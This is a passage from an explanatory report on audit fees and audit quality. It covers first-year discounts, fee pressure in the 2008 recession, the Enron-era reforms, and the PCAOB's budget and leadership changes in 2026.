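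Most companies that change auditor do so late enough in the year for this to matter. Barua and colleagues collected 46,970 yearly observations of American companies from 2004 to 2015, including 3,102 first-year audits. Only 17% of the changes happened in the first quarter of the financial year, and 62% of the companies that changed auditor disclosed only the new auditor's fee. Where companies disclosed both auditors' fees, the new auditor's average share of the total fell from 78% for appointments in the first quarter to 59% for those in the fourth.

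The researchers also asked those who had written the earlier studies which fees they had used, because none of the published articles included this information. Of the 27 studies that had counted only one auditor's fee, 23 found a significant discount. Four other studies had added the two auditors' fees together where possible, and only two of them found a significant discount. In Barua and colleagues' own data, the apparent discount ranged from about 2% to about 45%, depending on which fees they counted.

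They tried to remove the bias in three ways:

- They kept only the 1,179 changes for which the company disclosed both fees, and added the fees together. The total was about 6.5% higher than for companies that kept their auditor, probably because the new auditor repeated some of the old one's work.
- They looked at the new auditor's first full year, which is the year after the change. Fees were no different from those of other companies.
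- They adjusted the new auditor's fee for its date of appointment. They estimated that an auditor appointed at the very start of the year would charge about 15% more than normal.

The first method leaves out companies that chose not to disclose both fees, and the second misses any discount that lasted only until the year-end. The 15% figure is the least certain. Few auditors start at the beginning of the year, so the estimate relies on extrapolation, and the basic version of the test was only weakly significant. But the three methods have different weaknesses and none showed an average discount, and the old evidence for one can no longer be trusted.

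Clients that dismiss their auditor may still get a small discount. In the first full year after a dismissal, fees were about 2% lower than normal, whereas they were higher after an auditor resigned. But the clients that dismissed their auditor had paid more during the year of the change, which more than offset the later saving.

At least one group of companies does get larger discounts. In *Are Audit Fees Discounted in Initial Year Audit Engagements?*, Huang, Huang and Hairston (2026) studied foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States, using 5,568 yearly observations from 2007 to 2018. After correcting for the part-year bias, they still found that new auditors charged less. The discount varied with the regulatory environment and with how much business, including non-audit work, the client brought the auditor. First-year discounts may therefore exist in some parts of the market,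 even if the average American company does not get one.

### A discount and a loss are different things

Fees alone cannot show whether auditors low-ball in DeAngelo's sense, because that also depends on what the first audit costs. In the worked example, a normal yearly fee is 103.6 and the first audit costs 130. A new auditor that charged 15% more than the normal fee would get about 119 and still lose 11. If clients could switch auditors at no cost, the first and later fees would both be 102.7, so there would be no discount, but the auditor would still lose 27.3 in the first year.

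Barua and colleagues' finding counts against the exact version of the model, in which the first fee is always lower than later ones if switching costs the client anything. Their 15% premium suggests that new clients pay for at least part of the start-up work. One possible reason, which Barua and colleagues take from Chan's 1999 extension of the model, is that auditors specialise. A client that needs a particular expertise has fewer bidders, so those bidders have less reason to bid low.

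Cost records are better evidence. *What does an audit really cost?* (2022) compares fees with actual costs at regional audit firms. Even at a discount, new engagements generally brought in more than their variable cost and so contributed something to overheads, as the Cohen Commission had described. A discount of this kind doesn't create a loss that the auditor has to win back later. The largest firms, which audit most big public companies, may price differently.

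An outsider who can't see an auditor's costs can still check whether a low first-year fee rises later. The American Accounting Association's *The Effects of Audit Partner Industry Experience on Lowballing, Subsequent Audit Fees* summarises a study of how audit partners' experience affects first-year fees. Partners with more experience of the client's industry tended to charge less in the first year without raising fees steeply afterwards, which suggests that they could do the work more cheaply. Their audits were also better, judging by the accuracy of the accounts. Less experienced auditors often started low and then raised their fees significantly. The same check could help a buyer of automated assurance, since a genuine saving should last into the third year. The buyer would need to compare fees for full years, because a first fee that covers only part of a year would rise in the second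 year anyway.

### Discounts and audit quality

In *Audit fee lowballing*, Cho, Kwon and Krishnan (2021) focused on discounts of at least 30%, where any harm should be easiest to see. Auditors that gave these discounts raised their audit fees faster in later years than other new auditors did. They did not recover the money by selling more non-audit services, and clients that bought more of these services in the first year were less likely to get a steep discount. This goes against the SEC's fear that firms used audits as loss leaders for consulting. On several measures, recovering the discount did not lead to worse audits later. However, a part-year fee followed by a full-year fee can look like a steep discount and a quick recovery, so the results on quality depend on how well the researchers separated such cases from real discounts.

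In 2025 Elshafie reported lower fees in first-year audits but no difference in the auditors' effort, caution or quality. These results also fit the part-year explanation, since the new auditor may have charged less only because the old one had done some of the year's work.

Barua and colleagues used their corrected fees to test whether discounted first-year audits were worse. They looked at later restatements, warnings that a client might fail, adverse opinions on internal controls, and unusual accounting adjustments that can signal manipulated profits. They found no evidence that the discounted audits were worse. But they counted any fee below the one they predicted for that client as discounted, so a fee 1% below the prediction went into the same group as one 40% below. If only the steepest discounts harmed quality, the harm could be hard to detect in a group that broad.

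Not all the results are reassuring. Huang, Huang and Hairston found mixed evidence on quality among foreign companies. Barua and colleagues also cite a 2015 study of Chinese companies, in which first-year discounts were associated with more profit manipulation and more official sanctions for bad audits. The association held only when the partners who signed the audit changed along with the firm. Partners who move to a new firm with a client already know its business, so the harm appeared where the auditors had the most to learn, as one would expect if a low fee left too little money for that work.

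New clients are risky even at a full fee. Several of the failed audits that the Cohen Commission studied were the auditor's first or second for the client. The commission did not consider this conclusive, but it cited the risk, along with the repeated start-up costs, as a reason not to make companies change auditors every few years.

On balance, the evidence gives little support to the fear that first-year discounts usually damage American audits. It is less relevant to discounts like KPMG International's. An auditor that bids low for a new client chooses the price and can hope to raise it later. An established auditor that gives in to a threat has no such plan for recovering the money, and if it expects the lower fee to last, it can most easily save money by cutting audit work.

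## Company audits in the 2008 recession: what happened when fees were squeezed

The recession of 2007 to 2009 is the closest historical test of what established auditors do when clients across a whole market demand lower fees. The trade publication Compliance Week reported that researchers at the universities of Kansas and Pittsburgh followed nearly 2,000 American companies through the recession and found that almost half paid their auditor less in 2008. CFO, a magazine for finance chiefs, reported that fees fell by an average of 8% that year at companies with revenues of $100 million to $250 million that kept their auditor, and by 5% at those with revenues of $250 million to $500 million. Larger companies got only marginal reductions.

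Some companies got far larger fee cuts by changing auditor. In 2008 the telecoms company IDT almost halved its $4.3 million audit fee by replacing Ernst & Young with Grant Thornton, and it later brought the fee down to $1.3 million. CFO attributed part of the later reduction to better in-house accounting, which reduced the auditor's work. IDT had also sold 12 businesses. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant at the SEC, pointed out that the fee had fallen by more than the balance sheet had shrunk, and said investors did not want "the Wal-Mart audit".

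Audit fees at commercial banks rose by 15.3% in 2008, according to Audit Analytics' *A Review of Audit Fees as a Percentage of Revenue*. Studies of the wider market disagree about whether fees rose or fell. *Audit fee pressure and audit risk* (Sonu, Ahn and Choi, 2017) found that fees dropped significantly during the crisis, while *Audit fees, perceived audit risk, and the financial crisis of 2008* (Chen, Hua and colleagues, 2019) found that they increased. A recession pushes fees up because troubled companies need more auditing, and down because they are keener to save money. To see what fee pressure did, we therefore need to look at clients that paid less than their circumstances warranted.

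### Measuring fee pressure

Researchers rarely know what a client demanded, so they infer it from the fee. They fit a statistical model to the fees of many companies, use it to predict what each one would normally pay, and compare the prediction with the actual fee:

Fee pressure = predicted normal fee − actual fee

If a model predicts an audit fee of 100 and the company pays 86, fee pressure is 14. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For*, by Moon, Shipman and colleagues, fits a typical model to 29,440 yearly observations of American companies from 2006 to 2014. The model's inputs include each company's size, number of business segments, foreign income, debts, losses, internal control weaknesses, industry and city.

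These predictions are rough. Even after Moon and colleagues adjusted for how much each auditor generally charged, the fee was at least 23% below the prediction in a quarter of their observations. A discount like KPMG International's 14% would therefore not stand out.

Many of those fees were probably low because the audit was easy. A model that predicts fees can't account for whether a company keeps tidy records or answers its auditor's questions promptly. A 2015 study by Doogar and co-authors, cited by Moon and colleagues, found that gaps between predicted and actual fees persisted even when clients changed auditor. This suggests that the gaps largely reflect what a client costs to audit, whichever firm does the work.

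Mistaking easy audits for squeezed ones would tend to hide any harm from fee pressure, because a company with tidy records probably makes fewer errors. An opposite bias could exaggerate the harm. *Audit Firm Inspections and Fee Changes* (2011) argues that fee pressure is likely to be greater from clients with little demand for audit quality. Such clients may also keep worse accounts, in which case their attitude could cause both a low fee and a later restatement.

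### Misstatements among clients that paid too little

In the most direct test, *Fee pressure and audit quality*, Ettredge, Fuerherm and Li (2014) found that companies with more fee pressure in 2008 were more likely to have misstatements in their audited accounts. They concluded that auditors had made concessions to some clients that year and that audit quality was lower where they had.

In the working version that Compliance Week described, the effect appeared among clients of smaller audit firms. The researchers also found companies that paid less even though falling profits, growing size or greater complexity would normally have raised their fees, so easier audits are unlikely to explain the discounts. However, the study cannot rule out that the companies pressing hardest for discounts were already the most likely to misstate their accounts.

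*Pork Bellies and Public Company Audits*, by Brant Christensen and three co-authors, examines clients of the Big Four. It divides each client's audit fee by a score for the risk of misreporting, based on accounting and governance features that often accompany fraud. A low ratio means the auditor was paid little for the risk it took on. Fulcrum Inquiry (2014), a forensic accounting firm, summarised the results for 7,280 clients from 2006 to 2010. Over that period, audit fees became much less responsive to risk. Among riskier clients, 11.7% of those with a low ratio later restated their accounts, compared with 9.1% of those with a high ratio.

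That is 26 more restatements for every 1,000 clients, but low fees may not have caused all of them. The ratio uses the total fee, so small companies will tend to have low ratios even if they negotiated no discount, and they may also have weaker accounting departments. The pattern within the sample is more persuasive. Compliance Week reported that auditors who specialised in the client's industry were better at charging for risk, and so were auditors whose client had a former audit partner on its board. Christensen thought such a director might help the company recognise the risk and be more willing to pay for it.

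The same researchers noted that inspection results worsened around this time. At eight leading audit firms, the average share of inspected audits that failed rose from 16% in 2009 to 37% in 2010 and stayed near that level for the next two years. The timing fits a delayed effect of lower fees, but inspectors may also have become stricter. Daniel Goelzer, then acting chairman of the PCAOB, said inspectors would examine in 2011 whether a reduced budget had caused the deficiencies they found.

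### From a lower fee to a skipped step

A client negotiates the fee with a partner, but junior staff do most of the detailed testing. The fee affects them through a time budget, which sets the number of hours for each part of the audit. *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-off in Western Europe* (Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, 2002) cites a New Zealand survey by Cook and Kelley in which auditors blamed tight budgets on fee pressure in 50.4% of cases and on poor planning in 26.8%.

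Fee pressure can also affect how auditors plan for risk. Riskier clients should get more audit hours. *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (Nehme, Michael and Haslam, 2022) describes a 1999 study by Houston in which senior staff under fee pressure responded less to an increase in the client's risk when they budgeted hours. Christensen and co-authors later found the same weaker response to risk in audit fees.

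When the budgeted hours run out, an auditor has three choices. The first is to finish the work and report the overrun, which is honest but looks inefficient. The second is to finish the work and leave some or all of the extra hours off the timesheet. The client still gets a proper audit, but the employee gives up their own time. The third is to stop early and record the step as complete, which accountants call premature sign-off.

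McNair asked 150 American staff auditors in a 1991 study whether they had ever done such things to cope with a budget. Arnold and colleagues set out the answers alongside the penalty that firms usually imposed:

| Act | Auditors who admitted it | Usual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Took work home without charging for it | 67% | None |
| Under-reported hours | 63% | None |
| Accepted a client's weak explanation | 60% | Counselling |
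| Did not pursue a questionable item | 43% | Counselling |
| Reviewed documents superficially | 35% | Dismissal |
| Signed off a step early | 21% | Dismissal |

The figures include people who did these things only rarely, so they show how common the temptation is but are weak evidence of how many audits suffer. Their order does show that auditors mostly chose the acts that firms tolerated, and the most common of these did the client no immediate harm. Accepting a weak explanation is dangerous because the auditor has already found something odd but leaves a file that looks complete. In a 2004 study by Coram and co-authors, which Nehme and colleagues also review, time pressure directly increased auditors' acceptance of doubtful evidence.

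Unreported hours leave the next year's budget too small as well, so more staff miss it and face the same choice. Arnold and colleagues also warn that the false records lead firms to bid too little for new work.

In one study, 200 partners and managers in seven European countries considered a hypothetical case. They thought an auditor with a history of missing budgets was more likely to under-report hours, but not more likely to sign off early. This fits the idea that auditors use their own time before they cut back on the work. Nehme and colleagues surveyed Big Four staff in Britain and similarly found that auditors under budget and deadline pressure did a significant amount of work in their personal time.

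Nehme and colleagues cite a study in which premature sign-off became more common as budgets tightened, but less common when they were very tight. A moderate cut that staff can hide may do more harm than one so deep that someone has to ask for more hours.

### Selling other services under fee pressure

An audit office can also make up for a lower fee by selling its clients more profitable services. *When fee-pressured audit offices focus on non-audit services, financial statements suffer* (Roddel, 2018) describes a study of 561 American audit offices from 2004 to 2013 by Erik Beardsley, Dennis Lassila and Thomas Omer. The study found that offices under more fee pressure shifted further towards non-audit services. These services had room to grow because earlier restrictions had reduced them. Large listed companies paid $399 in non-audit fees for every $1 million of revenue in 2002 and $142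 in 2008, according to Audit Analytics.

*How Do Audit Offices Respond to Audit Fee Pressure* (Beardsley, Lassila and Omer, 2019) found more misstatements among clients of offices that responded to fee pressure by focusing on non-audit services than among clients of offices that also faced fee pressure but did not respond this way. A 2014 version of the paper (Beardsley, Omer and Lassila) found that growth in non-audit services was associated with more misstatements only where there was fee pressure, which makes it harder to blame these services in general.

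The harm occurred mainly in large offices. The researchers suggested that individuals there can shirk more easily and colleagues have more trouble monitoring one another, according to Accounting Today's *Audit firms goof more after lowering fees and providing non-audit services*. Ettredge and colleagues' working paper had found the problem in smaller firms. Both findings could be right if small firms mostly cut hours while large offices can draw on a consulting business, though neither study tested that explanation.

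Non-audit services can damage an audit even if the auditor would report every problem it found. *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows* (Roddel, 2020) describes a later study in which Beardsley, Andrew Imdieke and Omer investigated whether these services distract an office from its audits. They found that audit quality suffers in certain cases. An office that puts its best people on consulting has fewer of them to find errors. In DeAngelo's terms, the extra services then make the auditor less likely to discover a problem, as well as threatening its willingness to report one. A rule that only stops auditors from consulting for their own audit clients would not solve this problem.

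### Fee cuts that did no visible harm

Chen, Krishnan and Yu (2018), in *The relation between audit fee cuts during the global financial crisis*, found no damage from fee cuts in the same recession. They compared companies whose audit fees were cut during the crisis with companies whose fees were cut earlier or not at all. The two groups were about equally likely to restate their accounts or to receive a warning that they might fail, and the quality of their reported profits was similar.

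Banks are a harder test, because in 2008 they had strong reasons to understate their bad loans. Krishnan and Zhang (2014), in *Is there a relation between audit fee cuts during the global financial crisis*, studied banks' provisions, the money they set aside for expected loan losses. Among banks with Big Four auditors, those with larger fee cuts did less to inflate their profits by setting aside too little, and their provisions predicted later losses better. The one bad sign was that banks were slower to recognise losses if they had smaller auditors, were exempt from an audit of their internal controls and had a fee cut of more than 25%.

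The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. A fee cut is a fall from last year's fee, whereas fee pressure is how far the fee is below the normal one. A company that sold half its business and then paid its auditor 20% less got a fee cut, but may still have been paying a generous price. If a company's risks doubled while its fee stayed the same, there was no cut, but the auditor was underpaid. If only underpaying the auditor does harm, studies of fee cuts could easily miss that harm.

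Research is also mixed on whether higher fees buy better audits. Moon and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which clients that paid more than predicted restated their financial statements less often, and a 2014 study in which they restated them more often. Moon and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by separating two factors earlier researchers had combined: how expensive an auditor is across all its clients, and how much one client pays relative to that auditor's other clients.

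Auditors whose fees were one standard deviation above average had 16–26% fewer material misstatements among their clients. About 3.4% of the accounts in the sample contained a material misstatement, so this means five to nine fewer per 1,000 audits. But among clients of the same auditor, those that paid more had no fewer misstatements, and in some versions of the test they had more.

This result weakens the case against a single negotiated discount, because it suggests that an auditor brings much the same methods and training to all its clients. It does not settle the question, since differences between clients' fees mostly reflect things other than bargaining, such as hidden risks. It also does not show what happens when most of an auditor's clients demand a discount at once, which leaves the auditor with less to spend on training, technology and staff for everyone. Moon and colleagues found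 that money did matter at the level of the whole firm, although this link had weakened in more recent years.

### Material misstatements since 2005

Restatements became rarer after the recession, whereas lasting damage to American audits should have made them more common. *The State of Audit Quality*, by Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, counts the audited accounts that companies later had to withdraw because of a material error, omission or fraud. The share was about 8.5% for 2005, below 5% by 2007 and between 1% and 2% in recent years, with a slight rise at the end of the period in 2022. Since 2009 it has not exceeded 5% among clients of the Big Four, mid-sized firms or smaller firms.

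This is strong evidence against a general collapse in audit quality. Lower fees could still have harmed some clients' audits if improvements elsewhere outweighed the harm. Companies may also have become better at preparing their accounts. When only 2% of accounts are wrong, an auditor who approves everything without doing any work is right 98% of the time.

The restatement rate also counts only the misstatements that somebody finds. Doxey and colleagues argue that widespread undetected errors are unlikely, since new auditors, new executives, regulators and investors betting against a company all have chances to expose them. They cite a survey in which no executive admitted to financial statement fraud when asked directly, but an anonymous method put the rate at 12.4% of companies over five years. That estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 23.6%. An auditor under fee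 pressure may also be slower to notice a mistake in last year's accounts, which would lower the restatement rate even though audits had got worse.

Inspection results look worse than restatement counts. Between 2004 and 2021, the PCAOB found 4,412 deficient audits, but its inspections uncovered only 233 restatements. Inspectors check whether the auditor did enough work to justify its opinion, and an opinion can be right even without that work. Inspection results are more useful to a buyer worried about auditors doing too little checking, because skipped work should show up in the audit files before it shows up in the accounts.

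### Recession discounts and automation discounts

Auditors gained no new way to work faster during the recession, and many clients became harder to audit, so a discount had to come almost entirely from the auditor's margin, staff or checking. The harm that Ettredge and colleagues found is therefore a warning only about the part of an automation discount that exceeds what the auditor actually saves.

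Automation could hold fees down for longer than the recession did. An auditor in 2008 could accept a low fee for a year or two, hoping that fees would recover with the economy. A client that gets a discount because of automation will expect to keep it, so an auditor that has overestimated its savings from automation will face the same shortfall every year.

Researchers would also find it harder to detect a fee squeeze if automation lowered fees across the whole market. If they estimate the normal fee from what other companies pay in the same year, a discount that every company receives lowers that benchmark too, so measured fee pressure would be zero even if every auditor did fewer checks.

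Timesheets may be no more reliable. Suppose an audit used to take 1,000 hours, and the firm buys a tool that it expects to save 300. It sets a budget of 700, but the work still needs 800. Staff who finish the job and hide the overrun will record 700 hours, and so will staff who skip 100 hours of checks. In both cases the firm's records will show the full 300-hour saving, and the client will have evidence for asking for the same discount next year.

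## Enron and the reforms that followed: which safeguards protect auditors from clients

By the time the 2008 recession squeezed audit fees, the United States had rewritten its rules on auditors and their clients because of Enron, a Houston energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Lawmakers therefore worried about clients buying an auditor's goodwill with generous fees, and most of the rules they wrote address that danger rather than fees that are too low.

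### Andersen's dependence on Enron

The $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients act as a bond, which implies that Andersen had little to gain and a lot to lose by protecting Enron. But Enron was the Houston office's largest client, and David Duncan, the partner who led the audit, depended on it far more than the firm did.

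In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal email that a congressional committee later released, they considered whether the size of the fees might look like a threat to independence, and thought the fees could reach $100 million a year. They kept the client. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen removed Carl Bass, an in-house accounting expert, from Enron matters. Bass had objected to some of Enron's methods.

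In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Demetrios Logothetis blamed the way Andersen was organised. Partners had strong personal financial incentives, local offices operated more independently, and head office found it harder to enforce its standards. Even when people at Andersen knew the right accounting answer, the firm did not reliably act on it. In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen discovered at least some of the problems and failed to report them.

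After prosecutors charged Andersen in March 2002 over the destruction of Enron documents, many of its clients left, and the firm gave up auditing public companies that August. Simunic and Stein had called it extreme to assume that an auditor caught cheating would lose all its other clients, but Andersen came close to doing so. The threat of such a loss had not protected Enron's investors, because the people at Andersen who made decisions about Enron did not bear most of it.

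### What the rules require

The U.S. Sarbanes–Oxley Act (*Public Law 107–204*, 2002) created the PCAOB and set new limits on auditors of listed companies. The European Union followed with its Audit Regulation of 2014, which covers listed companies, banks, insurers and some others. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes a code that many national accounting bodies adopt, and the code's stricter rules on fees took effect in December 2022. The table gives the main rules for listed companies.

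| | United States | European Union | International ethics code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-audit services | Bans eight kinds, including bookkeeping, systems design and internal audit | Bans a longer list, including much tax work; caps the rest at 70% of the average audit fee over three years | Bans services that might leave auditors checking their own work |
| Choice of auditor | Independent audit committee appoints, pays and oversees | Audit committee offers at least two candidates after a tender | No equivalent rule |
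| Partner rotation | After 5 years | After 7 years, with a 3-year break | After 7 years |
| Firm rotation | None | After 10 years, or up to 20 with a tender and 24 with joint auditors; 4-year break | None |
| Dependence on one client | No percentage limit | Over 15% of the firm's fees for 3 years: audit committee reviews the threat, then allows at most 2 more years | Over 15% for 2 years: outside review; normally resign after 5 |
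| Contingent audit fees | Banned | Banned | Banned |

These rules would have changed some of Andersen's work for Enron. Andersen had taken over much of Enron's internal audit, which the American rules now forbid. If Enron's audit fee had been steady at $25 million, the European cap would have limited other permitted services to $17.5 million a year.

But the 15% tests would not have flagged Enron, because they compare a client's fees with the income of the whole firm, not of one office. The American hiring rule would not have stopped Andersen from auditing Enron either. It bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive, chief financial officer or top accounting executive worked on that audit for the firm within the past year, and Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, had left Andersen in 1991.

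Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez (2020), in *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle*, conclude that none of the usual remedies for conflicts of interest is entirely convincing. Most of those remedies protect the auditor's willingness to report problems, but a client that pays too little for a proper audit is more likely to make the auditor miss them.

### Limits on other services and contingent fees

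Limits on non-audit services mainly protect reporting, though they may also help discovery by keeping an office's best people on audits.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, tested whether non-audit services had harmed audits before the ban. Using fee data from the large audit firms for 1995 to 2000, they compared companies that later restated their accounts with similar companies that did not. Companies that bought systems design or internal audit from their auditor were no more likely to restate, although Congress later banned both services. Companies that bought more tax services restated less often. Only a miscellaneous group of other services was associated with more restatements.

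Auditors may learn about a client's accounts by doing its tax work, in which case a ban would deprive them of that knowledge. Companies that buy tax advice may also be better run. Either way, the study gives little support to a blanket ban, and it fits the finding from the recession that non-audit services did the most harm where auditors were also under fee pressure. We cannot tell from the study whether a ban prevents rare disasters like Enron, because they hardly affect an average.

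None of these limits stops a client from demanding a lower audit fee, but they close off one way for the auditor to absorb the cut, so it may resist harder or do less work instead. The ethics code goes further than the American and European rules by barring an audit firm from letting the other services it sells a client influence its audit fee, except where experience from that work makes the audit cheaper. A firm therefore can't discount an audit to win a consulting contract, but a client that wants only an audit can still press for a lower fee.

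In the United States, a company's audit committee must approve permitted services in advance. It can approve non-audit services late, but before the audit ends, if they total no more than 5% of what the company pays the auditor that year and nobody recognised them as non-audit services at the time.

The ban on contingent fees also protects reporting. The European Union defines contingent fees as fees set in advance to depend on the outcome of a transaction or the result of the auditor's work, such as a bonus for a clean opinion. A discount for using AI does not depend on the opinion, so the ban does not stop a client from asking for one. The client can still fire an auditor whose opinion it dislikes, which gives the auditor some of the incentive the ban was meant to remove.

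### Audit committees and the finance chief

At KPMG International, the finance chief led the fee talks. In an American listed company, the law gives that job to the audit committee, whose directors may not take consulting fees from the company or be affiliated with it. The committee sets the auditor's fee, and the company must pay it. This safeguard addresses fee pressure most directly, and it could protect both halves of audit quality, because a committee can pay for enough work to find problems and can keep an auditor whom managers want to dismiss for reporting them.

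*Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports* (Carcello and Neal, 2003) examined troubled companies whose auditors had warned that the company might fail. Companies whose audit committees were more independent were less likely to dismiss the auditor afterwards.

Beck and Mauldin (2014), in *Who's Really in Charge?*, used the recession to compare how much audit committees and finance chiefs influenced audit fees. They measured power largely by tenure. Fees fell further at companies with powerful finance chiefs and less at companies with powerful audit committees. Long-serving finance chiefs may also keep tidier books, which would justify some of the discount. But the result suggests that finance chiefs still influenced fees after the law had given the decision to audit committees.

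Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez argue that audit committees often fail as monitors because company insiders influence them. They want to give public investors more committee seats and, in companies with a controlling shareholder, to let the minority shareholders choose the auditor. Investors would have more reason than managers to pay for a thorough audit, but they also bear its cost and may not know how much work is enough.

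European companies must usually hold a tender before appointing a new auditor. They have to judge bids by criteria set in advance and take published inspection findings into account. But the regulation expressly allows them to negotiate directly with bidders and does not limit how much weight they give to price.

### Rotating partners and firms

A new partner sees the accounts afresh and has no long friendship with the managers, so rotation may help auditors both find problems and report them. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) presents unusually direct evidence from China, where the researchers could see the corrections auditors made to companies' draft accounts. Auditors made corrections more often in a departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first year.

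The increase before the handover may occur because a partner who knows that a colleague will soon take over the files has reason to put them in order, as if expecting a back-check. Partner rotation costs relatively little because the firm keeps its records and the rest of its team. It gives the client no new reason to ask for a discount, but it doesn't protect the auditor from such requests either, since the firm usually cares about the fee as much as the partner does.

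Rotating whole firms is more expensive. It should make it safer for an auditor to report problems near the end of its term, when it has no future audit fees to protect, although it may then hope to sell the client consulting. The new firm can miss problems because it has to learn the client's business.

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years since the 1970s, and researchers there have obtained records of auditors' hours as well as fees. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new auditors charged about 16% less than normal in their first year while working about 17% more hours, so their hourly fee was roughly 28% below normal. The part-year problem that Barua and colleagues found in American fees cannot explain this, because the new auditors did more work. Fees rose above normal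 in later years. The outgoing auditors charged about 7% more than normal in their last year, with no sign that they cut their hours.

This is much closer to DeAngelo's low-balling than anything in the American averages. The new auditors did not cut their hours in response to the low fee. But the quality of reported profits was lower in the first three years of the engagement than later, so the extra hours may not have made up for what the auditors had yet to learn. The researchers judged quality from accounting adjustments, which are an indirect measure.

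The U.S. Congress commissioned a study of mandatory audit firm rotation instead of requiring rotation. In *Required Study on the Potential Effects of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, the Government Accountability Office (2003) reported that most large audit firms expected first-year audits to cost over 20% more than later ones. It concluded that mandatory rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen auditor independence. In the earlier worked example, each change of auditor costs 40, including the new auditor's start-up work and the client's trouble. Spread over ten years, that adds about 4 a year to an audit costing 100, before interest.

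Rotation guarantees the client a chance to bargain, because several firms must bid for the work at once, but it can also limit the number of bidders. A European bank that has just rotated off one Big Four firm, and buys services from two of the others that its auditor may not provide, has only one of the four left to choose from unless it cancels some contracts. Rotation could therefore raise or lower fees, but the rule lets a client take the lowest bid.

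### Caps on dependence and published fees

An auditor can refuse an unreasonable discount more easily if it doesn't depend on the client's fees, so caps on the share of fees that can come from one client give it some bargaining power. They also make it safer to report bad news. The ethics code is looser for clients that are not public-interest companies. The firm has to consider an outside review only after such a client has provided 30% of its fees for five years in a row.

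A 15% cap on the share of income from any one client can be hard for small, specialised assessors to meet. A firm with equally valuable clients needs at least seven to stay below it, and an evaluator that works only for the largest AI developers might struggle to find that many. A strict cap would then force it to take other work or leave the market. If such evaluators left, the remaining assessors would be the large accounting and consulting firms, where an office can depend on one client even when the firm as a whole does not appear to.

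The SEC requires companies to publish what they pay their auditor, split into audit, audit-related, tax and other fees. Investors can see whether an auditor has a large consulting contract to protect, and most research on fee pressure depends on these figures. But a finance chief can also use them to show that a competitor pays less, even if the competitor has simpler accounts.

Figures on the audit work itself would help more. In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule that would have required larger audit firms to report measures such as staff workloads and partners' and managers' share of audit hours. The PCAOB withdrew the rule in February 2025, before it took effect.

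### Public inspection and penalties

Inspections can protect both discovery and reporting, because inspectors look for skipped work and for findings that the auditor ignored. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. It publishes the results but keeps much of what it finds about a firm's quality controls private.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act capped fines per violation at $100,000 for a person and $2 million for a firm. For intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent conduct, the caps were $750,000 and $15 million. Inflation adjustments have since raised all of these. Even the largest original fine was less than a third of what Enron paid Andersen in a year, so the PCAOB's power to bar an auditor from the market is a stronger threat.

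The U.S. Congress also made listed companies pay for the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, in proportion to their market value. An audit firm therefore cannot cut the PCAOB's income by switching to a more lenient inspector.

Some countries refused to let the PCAOB's inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors worked in those countries with others whose auditors worked in countries that admitted inspectors. Auditors who could face an inspection issued more warnings that clients might fail and reported serious weaknesses in internal controls more often, and their clients showed less sign of manipulating profits. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, such as how strict their own regulators are, so inspection may not explain all of the difference.

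DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied how American audit firms responded to criticism from inspectors. Firms with higher rates of deficiencies in their audits of internal controls went on to issue more adverse opinions on clients' controls. They issued more of these opinions to clients whose accounts were misstated, which suggests that they had become better at finding problems and not merely more cautious. Their fees also rose.

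That rise in fees makes inspection different from the other safeguards. An inspector will fault an audit with too little evidence even if the fee could not have covered more. An auditor that expects an inspection therefore has a reason to refuse a fee too low to cover the work, and it knows that its rivals face inspection too. The client can still demand a discount, but fewer auditors should be willing to skip checks to grant one.

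Clients pay for that discipline. Some of the extra work may also be paperwork of little use to investors, which would be consistent with there being far more deficient audits than restatements. The discipline also works only if auditors expect inspectors to be strict.

### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB survived an attempt to abolish it in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a bill to do so but the Senate removed the measure. It has since shrunk, and most of its leaders are new. Its budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million in 2026, and the chair's pay fell by 52%, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the acting chair expected staff numbers to fall from 864 to 817 over the year. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy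 and $350m budget for 2027* that the board has approved $350 million for 2027, about 12% less than in 2025. The SEC has yet to approve that figure.

Logothetis, the PCAOB's new chairman, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young and retired as an audit partner in 2019 (Bramwell, 2026, *Logothetis 'Deeply Honored' to Be Chosen to Lead PCAOB*). Audit experience helps a regulator understand the work but also raises doubts about independence. European law requires a three-year gap between working for an audit firm and governing its regulator, which Logothetis would easily meet. In August the PCAOB said it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

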